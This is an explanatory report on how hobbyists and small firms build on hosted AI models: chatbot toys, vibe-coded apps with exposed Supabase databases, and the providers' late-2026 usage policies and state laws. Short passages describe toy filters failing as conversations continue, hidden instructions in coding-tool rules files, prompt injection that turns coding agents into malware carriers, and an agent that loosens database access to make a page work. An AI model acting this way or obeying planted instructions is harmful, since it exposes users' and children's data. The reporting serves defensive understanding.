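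PIRG also looked at online advertising for the toys and counted more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. Other sellers named Anthropic or xAI. The true numbers could be lower, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and some claimed to use both OpenAI and Google. They could also be higher, because toymakers don't have to advertise their supplier.

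### Other toys and other testers

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. The organisation, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable, although all three toys had guardrails. Klein's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) reports that the tests were run with someone posing as a child. The percentage depends heavily on what that person chose to ask, so it doesn't show how often the toys give unsuitable answers in ordinary play.

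Common Sense Media found that some of the toys' answers about science and history sounded confident but were wrong. A classifier that looks for harm to minors isn't designed to catch such errors. The organisation rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and advised against AI toys for children aged 5 and under.

In December 2025 PIRG reported that a second company's toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, had discussed sex. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as 3. The company told NBC News it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again and told researchers where to find bleach and knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 GoLabs AI Panda also gave explicit answers and a ten-point list of places to look for knives.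 Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

PIRG also found faults that had little to do with what a model writes. Ropet's robotic pet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that the company claims prevents this. A model provider would have trouble detecting this fault from the text it receives.

British campaigners used similar methods. Alliance 4 Children found at least 28 AI toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing. One of them, a plush bunny, gave sexualised replies to an adult posing as a young child. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the government is investigating.

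### The providers' answer

OpenAI has responded to each of PIRG's reports in much the same way, saying that its rules apply to every developer on the API, that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors, and that it acts against developers who break the rules. It also told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use them. Anthropic told NBC that developers must follow its policies, while Google and xAI didn't reply.

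These measures didn't stop Kumma before PIRG bought one. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), OpenAI's suspension came after PIRG's report, and OpenAI hasn't said that its own monitoring found the problem first. The public record probably underrepresents cases that OpenAI caught itself, though, because a toymaker it had quietly cut off would have little reason to announce it.

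Toys are difficult for classifiers because words that are acceptable from an adult can be a serious violation from a four-year-old. If the toy turns speech into text before sending it, the provider also doesn't receive the child's voice, the clearest clue to age. The system prompt may help, since developers generally have to instruct a model to talk like a teddy bear. A provider could look for such instructions and check those accounts more closely.

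A provider could also search shops for toys advertised as using its models, as PIRG did. Buying 25 toys at Kumma's price would cost about $2,500. The search would miss toys whose sellers don't name the model and include some whose sellers name it falsely. But the provider could check the toys it bought against its own traffic, which PIRG couldn't do.

A provider may not know which products contain its model, especially if a toymaker accesses the model through a gateway. Parents know even less. Curio's customers have to read the privacy terms to learn that OpenAI may receive their child's data, and Murray and colleagues couldn't tell for certain which model Miko 3 used.

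Suspension also cuts off only the provider's own models, so it is a weaker penalty when a developer can switch suppliers. In early 2021, Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, depended entirely on OpenAI for its language models. By late 2025, Kumma's owners could choose another company's model from a menu, and FoloToy was soon advertising one from ByteDance's platform.

The suspension may still have helped. FoloToy's bear improved after the company lost its access, whereas Alilo promised a review after similar publicity and its bunny failed again. But two companies are too few to show that the suspension caused the improvement, especially since FoloToy says it also changed its filters.

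In November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that the toys are safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law, and eBay said it keeps its policies under review.

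Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed two toys PIRG had tested, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), and California is due to pause sales of such toys on 1 January. A shop can withdraw a toy without knowing which model is inside it, but no shop can withdraw the homework helper, because its thirty children reach it through a link.

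## App builders and personal agents, 2025 to 2026: the effect of default settings

The parent who made the homework helper could program, but by 2026 people could make an application without knowing how. App builders such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 let people describe an application in ordinary language. An AI model writes the code, and the builder puts the application online. By April 2026 Lovable alone had eight million users, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026).

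Somebody still has to decide who can open the application and whose records each visitor can read. Many users don't know they have to make these decisions, so the default settings apply.

### From a description to a public link

Suppose a parent with no training asks Lovable for a homework helper where each child can log in and look back at old questions. The application needs a database to store the questions, and Lovable gets one from Supabase, a company that rents out databases. People who build on Lovable "never ask for a database", according to Supabase's *Customer Stories*. Lovable works out what the application needs, sets up the project and builds the tables.

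The parent doesn't need to buy a web address either, because Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the hosting company Netlify all let users publish applications on the companies' own domains. This also makes the applications easy for strangers to find. The security firm RedAccess found thousands by searching for those domains, according to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*.

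Access control can fail in several ways. The page may have no log-in. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that, according to RedAccess, some app builders made applications public unless the user changed a setting. A page may also have a log-in while the database behind it responds to requests from anyone. The log-in code itself can also be wrong. In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found an application on Lovable that gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users.

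### A table that anyone can read

The database problem is the best documented, and the homework helper shows how it works. Lovable creates a table called "questions", in which each row contains a question a child has asked, the answer and a code that identifies the child. When a child logs in, the page in their browser asks the database for that child's rows.

In the original version, the parent's own program received each message first and could check who was asking. Here the browser contacts Supabase directly. Its request includes a key that identifies the project, and any visitor can find this key in the page's code. Supabase designed the key to be public, so it can't keep anyone out.

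The database has two other ways to keep people out. *Grants* determine whether a type of visitor, such as someone who hasn't logged in, can use a table at all. *Row-level security* determines which rows that visitor can use. The helper needs a rule equivalent to `auth.uid() = user_id`, which requires the logged-in person's identity to match the owner recorded in the row.

Until 2026, a new table in a standard Supabase project came with grants that let anyone, logged in or not, read, add, change and delete rows. Unless someone switched on row-level security, nothing limited that access. A stranger could open the helper's page, look at the request it sends, and change it to fetch all thirty children's questions instead of one child's. The stranger could also edit or delete them.

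The parent would probably never notice. If they test the helper by logging in as their own child, they see only that child's questions, because the page requires nothing beyond that login.

Matt Palmer, who works for Lovable's rival Replit, found this fault on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He could read the email addresses of about 500 users by altering one request. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a second test two months later. The site then seemed to check requests from logged-in users, but he could avoid the check by removing the log-in details from the request. He added a record for himself and marked it as paid, without paying.

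The parent therefore has to write suitable access rules as well as switch on row-level security. If the parent switches it on without writing any rules, the database returns no rows and the helper appears to be broken. A rule that lets everybody read everything would make the helper work again, and the parent, or the AI model making the repair, could easily stop there because an overly loose rule causes no visible fault.

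### What the scans counted

Several teams have looked for such faults in large numbers of applications. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the altered request on each. They found 303 exposed database addresses across 170 projects. The data included phone numbers, payment details and the developers' own API keys.

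In 2025, the security company Escape examined about 5,600 applications, some 4,000 of them made with Lovable, using a process described in its *Methodology*. It found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as API keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data. One application can have many vulnerabilities, so these figures don't show what share of applications was affected. For legal and ethical reasons, Escape left out sites it could identify as educational or health-related, so a homework helper should not have been in its sample.

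In May 2026 RedAccess reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from four companies. Axios reports that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, but WIRED reports that 5,000 applications were open to anyone with the address and that close to 2,000 of those seemed to reveal private data. The table uses WIRED's figures because they are more specific.

Three more scans followed that year. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covered applications that used Supabase. In September the security firm UpGuard reported that it had read 16,326 Supabase databases without any credentials. UpGuard blamed applications built by AI coding agents, according to Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026), and had checked about 300,000 websites, according to Abbi Labs'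 *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. In November the Hamburg firm Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published an analysis of Lovable projects, which KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarises.

| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | Projects with exposed database addresses | 170 (10.3%) |
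| Escape, 2025 | About 5,600 applications | Vulnerabilities | Over 2,000 (no share of applications) |
| RedAccess, May 2026 | 380,000 public assets | Unprotected applications | About 5,000 (1.3%) |
| | | Those that seemed to reveal private data | Close to 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 applications using Supabase | Applications with any flaw | 1,046 (98%) |
| | | Those with tables anyone could read | 39 (3.6%) |
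| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | Databases with tables anyone could read | 16,326 (5.4%) |
| | | Those holding personal data | 9,104 (3.0%) |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Projects that returned email addresses without a log-in | 7,403 (21.4%) |

### Why the rates differ so much

Symbiotic Security's 98% figure mostly reflects a minor flaw. The company counted 1,046 sites with at least one flaw, and the same number lacked a Permissions Policy header, a setting that tells the browser which features, such as the camera, a page may use. The company rates the missing header as low severity.

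The article's more alarming figures also need careful reading. It reports a critical or high-severity flaw on 313 sites, but it counts the public Supabase key as high-severity, and it found that key in the code of 308 sites. The same article explains that the key is public by design.

Symbiotic Security also reports that strangers could delete records on 172 sites, over four times as many as the 39 where they could read tables. Some of the 172 may be false alarms, because when row-level security hides every row from a stranger, the database can still report that a delete request succeeded even though it deleted nothing. The article doesn't settle whether this happened, because it describes a scanner that attempts to change and delete data, but also says the scanner modifies nothing.

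RedAccess's percentages are the lowest partly because its denominator, 380,000 assets, covers everything it found publicly accessible, including pages meant to be public. Wix, which owns Base44, said that the owners of two of the allegedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose.

Crissy Field's result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Of the 34,545 projects, 24,664 sent some database records to visitors on the first page without requiring a log-in, as a shop's catalogue or a list of events normally would. Crissy Field says some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data, so its figure isn't a confirmed leak rate. It took the projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and doesn't consider them representative of all Lovable applications.

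The scans by Palmer, Symbiotic Security and UpGuard are the easiest to compare, because each tested whether a stranger could read a database table. They found rates of 10.3%, 3.6% and 5.4%, respectively. Palmer and Low looked only at homepages, and UpGuard checked each site only for a table called "users", so both probably missed some exposed data. The true rate for such applications may well be around one in twenty or one in ten. In May 2026, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. Differences in the sites chosen or in what counted as open might explain the much higher rate.

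A percentage also doesn't show how much the leaks differ. RedAccess found exposed applications containing a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, with their dinner reservations, as well as conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a school's lesson recordings and student data. Crissy Field found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

Nearly all of these teams had a commercial interest in their findings. Escape, RedAccess, Symbiotic Security, UpGuard and Crissy Field are in the security business, and Palmer's employer competes with Lovable. Escape cited the 2,000 vulnerabilities it had found when it raised $18 million. The leaks are real, and Axios checked several itself, but a company that sells scans has an incentive to put 98% in its headline rather than 3.6%.

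### The missing comparison

These figures don't show that vibe-coded applications are worse than hand-written ones, because researchers seldom scan small hand-written applications in the same way.

The mistake is older than vibe coding. Google's Firebase also lets a browser talk directly to a database, with access rules as the only protection. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan that found about 900 applications with missing or faulty rules, which exposed about 124 million records, including 20 million passwords. That was almost a year before anyone used the term "vibe coding". Only 24% of the site owners the researchers warned fixed the problem, so human programmers don't always act on warnings either.

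The Next Web cites an analysis of 470 proposed code changes on GitHub, in which AI-written code had flaws at 2.74 times the rate of human-written code. This suggests that the AI models make matters worse, but a flaw in a proposed change does not necessarily leave a database open. Hobbyists who once tried to write their own access rules may have done no better than Lovable does.

Even if applications made with app builders leaked data no more often than others, there would be more leaks because there would be more applications. App builders also bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have stored anyone's data. Dor Zvi, RedAccess's chief executive, told Axios that his mother was vibe coding with Lovable and said, "I don't think she will think about role-based access."

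### Three reports to Lovable

Lovable had several chances to deal with these faults before they became news. Palmer first raised the Linkable problem on X, and Lovable told him there was no issue, according to Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*. Palmer says Lovable then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down. He emailed the results of the wider scan on 21 March 2025. Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but never addressed the findings.

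On 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir showed publicly that he had found the same weakness. He had extracted home addresses, personal debts and API keys from Lovable sites. Palmer then gave Lovable 45 days before he would publish. Lovable released a security scan ten days later, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everyone in would pass.

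Palmer published on 29 May, and the fault received an entry in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

The second report came from Khan, who found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in the application with the reversed log-in. The application was a teaching tool that Lovable had featured on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The vulnerabilities exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, and some of the users were probably minors. Khan reported the problem through Lovable's support channel, and Lovable closed his ticket without responding.

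The third fault was in Lovable's own system. With as few as five requests, anyone with a free account could read another user's public projects, including the source code and any database passwords written into it. A security researcher reported this through the company's bug bounty programme on 3 March 2026. Lovable fixed the fault for new projects but left older ones exposed, then closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. The researcher went public on 20 April.

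Lovable initially said that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that the behaviour was intentional. It then blamed unclear documentation, and after that HackerOne, which handled the reports for it. Later the same day it partly apologised. One affected project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit, and its records included people's names, job titles and payment-account codes. A small charity could have done everything Lovable asked and still had this data exposed, because it had no control over Lovable's own access checks.

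### Who is responsible for the database

Lovable disputes the 2025 catalogue entry, arguing that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Its documentation also tells users to make sure their application is secure enough for its purpose. When *Handelsblatt* showed it Crissy Field's findings, Lovable called the problem industry-wide.

Other companies in the chain take a similar position. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied to RedAccess that users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting with one click. Wix compared a public application to a public web page. Supabase (2026) wrote in a review of its 2025 security work that it secures the platform, while the security of each application "remains the responsibility of each customer".

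Palmer thinks the app builders should make applications secure by default. He argues that they can now give people who have never learned about security the kind of databases and log-ins that once took professionals days or weeks to set up. In his view, leaving security to these users, or blaming them for not knowing about it, endangers both them and the people whose data they collect.

The companies have a point about intentions, since only the parent knows whether a table contains children's questions or a list of meeting dates for the whole town. An app builder that locked everything would break many harmless sites. Masad's answer is also fair for an application that is simply open to the public, because the user can understand that choice.

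It is much less fair to hold the parent responsible for row-level security. Lovable's software added a database the parent never asked for and wrote the table, and the parent can't read the rule that controls who sees the data. The software could make every new table private and ask the parent, in plain words, who should be able to see the children's questions. The parent could answer that and could reasonably be held responsible for the answer.

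Lovable and Wix also complained that RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses of the exposed applications, and Masad said it had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press. Without an address, a builder can't notify the application's owner. Some of the applications Axios had seen were no longer public two days later, after the companies had been notified, so at least some owners or builders could act quickly once they knew.

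### The defaults that changed

Lovable and Supabase have both changed their systems since Palmer's report. Most of the changes protect only new projects or tables.

| Change | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase, 2025: row-level security is on by default for tables made in its dashboard | Tables that a person creates by hand | Tables made by other tools, unless the owner turns on a further setting |
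| Supabase, 2025: warning labels and email alerts | Owners who read them | Owners who don't, or don't understand them |
| Lovable: a quick scan whenever a user publishes | Missing access rules, among other faults | Faults that only the deeper scan finds, which the user has to start |
| Supabase, from 30 May 2026: new tables in new projects are closed to browsers until someone grants access | New projects | Every older project |
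| Supabase, from 30 October 2026: the same for new tables in existing projects | Anything added after that date | Tables that already exist |

The 2026 change is the most important because a forgotten setting now leaves a table closed and causes an error in the application, whereas under the old default it left the table open and the application worked normally. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that the old default dated from a time when a person reviewed each change and protected new tables as part of that review. Now agents, scripts and AI platforms also create tables, often with nobody checking.

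If the parent had made the helper in early 2026, the children's questions would still be as exposed in December unless the parent had switched on row-level security, added a rule for each table and withdrawn any access that strangers don't need. KIberblick suggests testing the result from an account that should have no rights, which takes a few minutes and needs no knowledge of databases. The parent could create a thirty-first pupil and see whether anyone else's questions appear. This would show whether the page reveals too much, but not whether someone could get more from the database by altering the request. To check that, the parent would need Supabase's Security Advisor, which lists exposed tables, or a friend who knows how to alter requests.

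Supabase planned to email the owners and administrators of every active project four times about the change. Someone who had Lovable build a homework helper from a one-sentence description may not know what Supabase is and could easily mistake the emails for spam.

Lovable offers a security overview of all an organisation's projects only on its paid Business and Enterprise plans, and scans for personal data within that overview only on Enterprise. These features make sense for a company with hundreds of projects, but a parent storing children's questions might benefit more than a company would from being told that a table contains personal data, because a company is more likely to have somebody who already knows.

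There isn't yet good evidence of how much the new defaults have helped. The projects in Crissy Field's analysis date from December 2025 to September 2026, so many were probably created before Supabase changed its defaults for new projects, and all were created before the October change. The analysis is therefore weak evidence for KIberblick's conclusion that little had changed across the board since the spring. The 10.3% of 2025 and the 21.4% of 2026 aren't comparable, because Palmer counted exposed databases and Crissy Field counted email addresses, some of which were meant to be public. A fairer test would use the same method to scan projects created shortly before and shortly after 30 May 2026.

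### When an agent sets up the database

Knight (2026) reported in December, in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, that agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases. A hobbyist's agent will therefore often see the new error message first, and may fix the problem before the hobbyist knows there was one.

The message, written with agents in mind, names the missing permission and supplies the command to grant it. Supabase says this lets an agent correct itself. In Supabase's example, the command lets people who haven't logged in read the table. An agent whose only goal is to get the page working could run that command without also switching on row-level security. Strangers could then read the children's questions again, this time because the agent had explicitly granted them access without a human making the decision.

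Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the access rules as a unit, and to add this to their coding tool's standing instructions. It also publishes a ready-made set of instructions, called a skill, that they can install. This approach resembles the forum advice to name particular flaws. It depends on the owner knowing that such instructions exist, and the parent who started with one sentence about a homework helper has little reason to look for them.

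Attackers can also exploit instruction files. Researchers at the firm Pillar Security showed that someone could hide malicious instructions in the configuration files that two popular coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, read before they start work. They called this a "rules file backdoor". A hobbyist who copies a stranger's file because it promises safer code could get less safe code instead, and might not see the hidden instructions even if they read the file first. In March 2026, another demonstration, Agent Commander, used prompt injection to turn coding agents into remotely controlled tools for delivering malware. Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often this happens to hobbyists.

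People who run agents also depend on the settings of the services their agents use. Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within three days, someone got into its Supabase database, which had no row-level security. The breach exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the codes that programs use in place of a password. Anyone who copied a token might have been able to act as the account it belonged to. Owners could not have protected their tokens in Moltbook's database by changing the settings on their own agents.

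## Approval and identity checks return in 2026, and laws reach small operators

Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's on November 20. OpenAI's policy brings back an approval requirement, four years after the company stopped reviewing ordinary applications. This time the requirement applies to gateways, which are services that resell or pass on direct access to models.

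### Who needs OpenAI's approval

Under the new policy, OpenAI must review and approve any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" before that access begins. An application doesn't need approval just because it uses a model to power its own features, so the homework helper is exempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out that the exemption covers only the approval rule. The parent must therefore still follow the rest of the policy.

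The policy sets no minimum size for a gateway. A hobbyist who pays for one API key and shares it with ten friends through a small relay program seems to be giving them direct access, so on a plain reading the hobbyist would need approval. A Discord bot that passes on whatever members type and posts the raw answer is harder to classify, because it is an application whose only feature is access to the model.

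According to EconoTimes, approved gateways must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any problems and align their enforcement. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article by the Chinese publication 字母榜, takes the last duty to mean that if one gateway bans a user, the others must refuse that person too.

These duties exist because OpenAI's monitoring works less well through a gateway, which may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. OpenAI can't single out a customer who misuses the model unless the gateway sends safety identifiers.

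These codes may not be enough to enforce a ban across gateways. The codes won't match if two gateways scramble the same email address differently. A banned user can also sign up with another address.

### Resold access

Some gateways buy access from OpenAI or a cloud company. Others draw on pools of accounts that are mostly stolen, leaked or bought at a discount, which lets them charge as little as 5% to 30% of the official price, according to 字母榜. One seller on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, offered unlimited use for 44.9 yuan a month.

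A hobbyist who buys cheap resold access may not get the model they paid for. 字母榜 describes a study, *Real Money, Fake Models*, that compared resold access with the official APIs. The resold access performed up to 47.21% worse, and its safety behaviour was unpredictable. In 45.83% of tests meant to identify a model from its answers, the result didn't match the advertised model. A developer who tests an application through such a service can't be sure which model they tested.

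A second study in the same article, *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free services to see whether they attack their own customers. Nine inserted malicious code into replies, 17 tried to steal decoy Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency. Most did none of this, but a single malicious service can harm someone whose agent runs code automatically.

Resold access also helps attackers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

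People who sell access from stolen accounts are unlikely to apply for approval, so OpenAI still has to find and close those accounts. The approval rule has more effect on gateways that operate openly. 字母榜 thinks OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models and reportedly serves over five million developers, is best placed to pass the review. It expects more trouble for b.ai, which was founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun and had more than two million users by early July. Customers of b.ai can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, which makes them difficult to investigate or exclude.

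字母榜 also suspects that OpenAI has commercial motives. Cheap resellers take revenue from OpenAI, and approved gateways could do part of its policing and reach customers it can't easily serve. This is speculation, and a rule that protects revenue can also protect safety.

A small developer who depends on a gateway can't apply on its behalf. If OpenAI rejects the gateway, the developer has to find another route to the model or switch models, then retest the app.

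### Children, high-stakes actions and training

The new policy is more specific about children. OpenAI prohibits uses that expose minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, shame their bodies, or encourage dangerous challenges. It also prohibits sexual or violent role-play involving minors. It may not be clear to a history club whether this rule covers a chatbot that acts out a Viking raid.

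The parent still can't tell from the policy whether the homework helper may serve eleven-year-olds, but the policy is clearer about what the helper must not do.

OpenAI requires human review before a model's action takes effect in high-stakes areas, including education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, law and medicine. The rule covers transactions, submissions and "other steps" as well as decisions, so it applies to agents. Someone whose agent fills in a rental application would have to check it before the agent sends it. The helper can still explain density without review, but a person must review the decisions of a tool that chooses which pupils get into a school.

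Tailored advice has a stricter rule. If giving the advice normally requires a licence, the developer needs "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" and must not suggest that the AI itself holds a qualification.

The longest addition bars developers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce training material for a model intended as an alternative to OpenAI's own. This covers writing training examples, scoring another model's answers and choosing which data to keep. It applies even if someone else does the training or the outputs originally came from ordinary use of a product. OpenAI's reason is that training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

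The parent could save a year of the helper's answers and use them to train a small science tutor that runs on a laptop. This would save money and keep the children's questions off OpenAI's computers. But unless the parent's agreement with OpenAI allows an exception, it would probably break the rule, because the new tutor replaces OpenAI's model. Using the same answers to compare two models is fine.

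OpenAI's policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing safeguards, but the company also advises developers to test their applications with hostile questions. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to punish the parent for testing the homework helper, though the policy doesn't define the limits of permitted testing. A volunteer who wanted to check other people's custom GPTs would have more reason to worry.

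### Anthropic's rules on regions and subscriptions

Anthropic allows authorised resellers but prohibits reselling or passing on access to its model, Claude, "through unauthorized means". The ban includes services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is making the request.

The regional limits affect businesses as well as individuals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), they apply to an organisation that is incorporated or based in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

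Many hobbyists put their work on the open web. Anthropic's policy forbids developers from providing access, explicitly including access for end users, in violation of its regional rules. A developer in Leeds with a free public chatbot may therefore break the rule when someone opens it in an unsupported country. Blocking visitors by country takes little work but won't stop someone who disguises their location.

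The rule on subscriptions follows a dispute over third-party agents. A Claude subscription has a fixed monthly price, while the API charges for each request, so people who ran busy agents had a reason to connect them to a subscription. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside tools that impersonated Claude Code, its own coding program, according to AI Hackers. In February it changed its consumer terms on how users may connect agents such as OpenClaw, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can run commands and manage tasks for its owner.

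OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow users to connect their ChatGPT accounts, including some features, to an outside tool through "Sign in with ChatGPT". The terms for OpenAI's own agents make the owner responsible for what an agent does and for supervising it in a way that suits the task.

| What the small developer wants to do | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
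|---|---|---|
| Use a model inside an application | No approval needed; the rest of the policy applies | Allowed in supported regions; the rest of the policy applies |
| Give others direct access to the model | Needs review and approval | Only through authorised means |
| Connect a tool to a user's subscription | Possible through "Sign in with ChatGPT", under separate terms | Services may not route requests through consumer subscriptions |
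| Train another model on the answers | Prohibited for substitutes, unless the agreement allows it | Prohibited without authorisation |
| Automate decisions about jobs or housing | A person must review them | A qualified person must review them, and the people affected must know that AI was involved |

Neither policy requires every developer to prove who they are, but checks are more common for particular models and subjects. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences let people apply to have certain real-time safeguards adjusted. A security hobbyist with no employer could find it harder to qualify than someone at a known firm, depending on what evidence the cybersecurity programme accepts.

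### Bans and appeals

Anthropic says that a blocked reply does not by itself mean someone broke the rules. OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Makers of custom GPTs have less protection, because OpenAI may remove a GPT "at any time for any reason" without notifying its maker.

In October 2026, a developer complained publicly that a provider had closed an account for reverse engineering a television. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart, or studying its software, to find out how it works. The complaint gives only one side, so it can't show whether the ban was a mistake or a response to other activity on the account.

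Some security requests are difficult for an automatic system to classify, because someone who wants to remove advertisements from their own television may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to break into other people's. Anthropic's policy allows security research on systems the user owns, but the system can't verify from the text of a request who owns the television.

Providers have good reason to ban accounts quickly. An attacker can do a lot of damage with a stolen account in a weekend, and an agent can attack many targets while a human reviewer reads one file. In the most serious cases, people could die because of a delay. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects that someone may be using its tools to plan violence. Explaining a ban in detail could also help an attacker avoid detection next time.

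But automatic bans also shut out honest people. A system that wrongly flagged one honest account in a thousand would ban 4,000 developers for every four million honest ones it checked. A bank that loses access can call its account manager, but the parent might have only an appeal form while thirty children go without a helper. Without a stated reason, the parent can't tell whether the problem was one pupil's messages, a leaked API key or a fault in the system prompt, and so can't fix it.

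These aims conflict less than they seem to. A provider could suspend an account at once, then name the rule involved and the date of the activity, and have a person consider the appeal, all without revealing how its detection works. According to 字母榜, OpenAI said in its announcement about gateways that enforcement should be consistent, proportionate and based on documented behaviour. It also said it would reconsider a restriction after a meaningful change in behaviour, commitments or safeguards, but gave no details of the procedure.

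Bans will matter more if gateways enforce them jointly. At present, a developer whom OpenAI bans by mistake may still reach the same model through a gateway. Joint enforcement would remove that option for both abusers and wrongly banned developers.

### Leaving for open models

Developers who dislike a provider's terms can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They can run a small one at home or pay a hosting company to run a larger one, and some hosts place few restrictions on its use.

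A downloaded open model includes its safety training, unless someone has removed it, but not the provider's monitoring. A developer who moves the homework helper to one has to replace that monitoring or do without it.

Some people run open models for reasons other than avoiding rules. The therapist on r/LocalLLaMA ran one to protect patients' privacy, and the parent might do the same for the children. OpenAI's teen-safety policies work with its open-weight safety model, so a careful developer can add a filter to anyone's model.

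It is harder to establish whether stricter terms push risky use towards open models. Some of AI Dungeon's players moved after the 2021 filter, and FoloToy apparently did after its suspension. 字母榜 expects a crackdown on gateways to send customers to other models, which they could switch to with almost no difficulty because the same gateways already offer them.

The British report shows that some attackers use open models, but it doesn't show that they chose them because of strict terms on hosted models. The rise in attacks began in September, before either November policy took effect. The attackers may have chosen open models because they were cheap. Others used resold access to hosted models, which suggests they still found those models worth using.

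Nobody has yet tracked developers before and after a change in terms to see where they went. OpenAI's rule is only two weeks old, so the effect of the November policies can't be known yet. Some people who want what the rules forbid will probably leave, but a parent with a working homework helper has little reason to rebuild it elsewhere.

### When the law applies to one person

A developer can change providers to avoid a usage policy, but the law applies whichever model they use.

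California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It sets no minimum revenue, staff or number of users, so one person running a companion chatbot website can be an operator.

The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and game characters that talk only about the game. Samantha, which Jason Rohrer built for Project December to act as a friend, would very probably have been covered if the law had existed then. The homework helper probably isn't covered, as long as it sticks to science. The answer would be less clear if the parent gave it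 a name and had it remember each child and ask about their day.

An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service, and publish the details. Writing this procedure might take a hobbyist an evening. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, so a lawsuit could cost a hobbyist far more than the project ever earned.

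Other states restrict particular uses. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* reports that Illinois prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it, and that Nevada and Utah have banned or strictly regulated it. The law firm notes that these laws closely match the providers' policies. A lone developer whose chatbot offers therapy could therefore break state law and lose access to the model because of the same feature.

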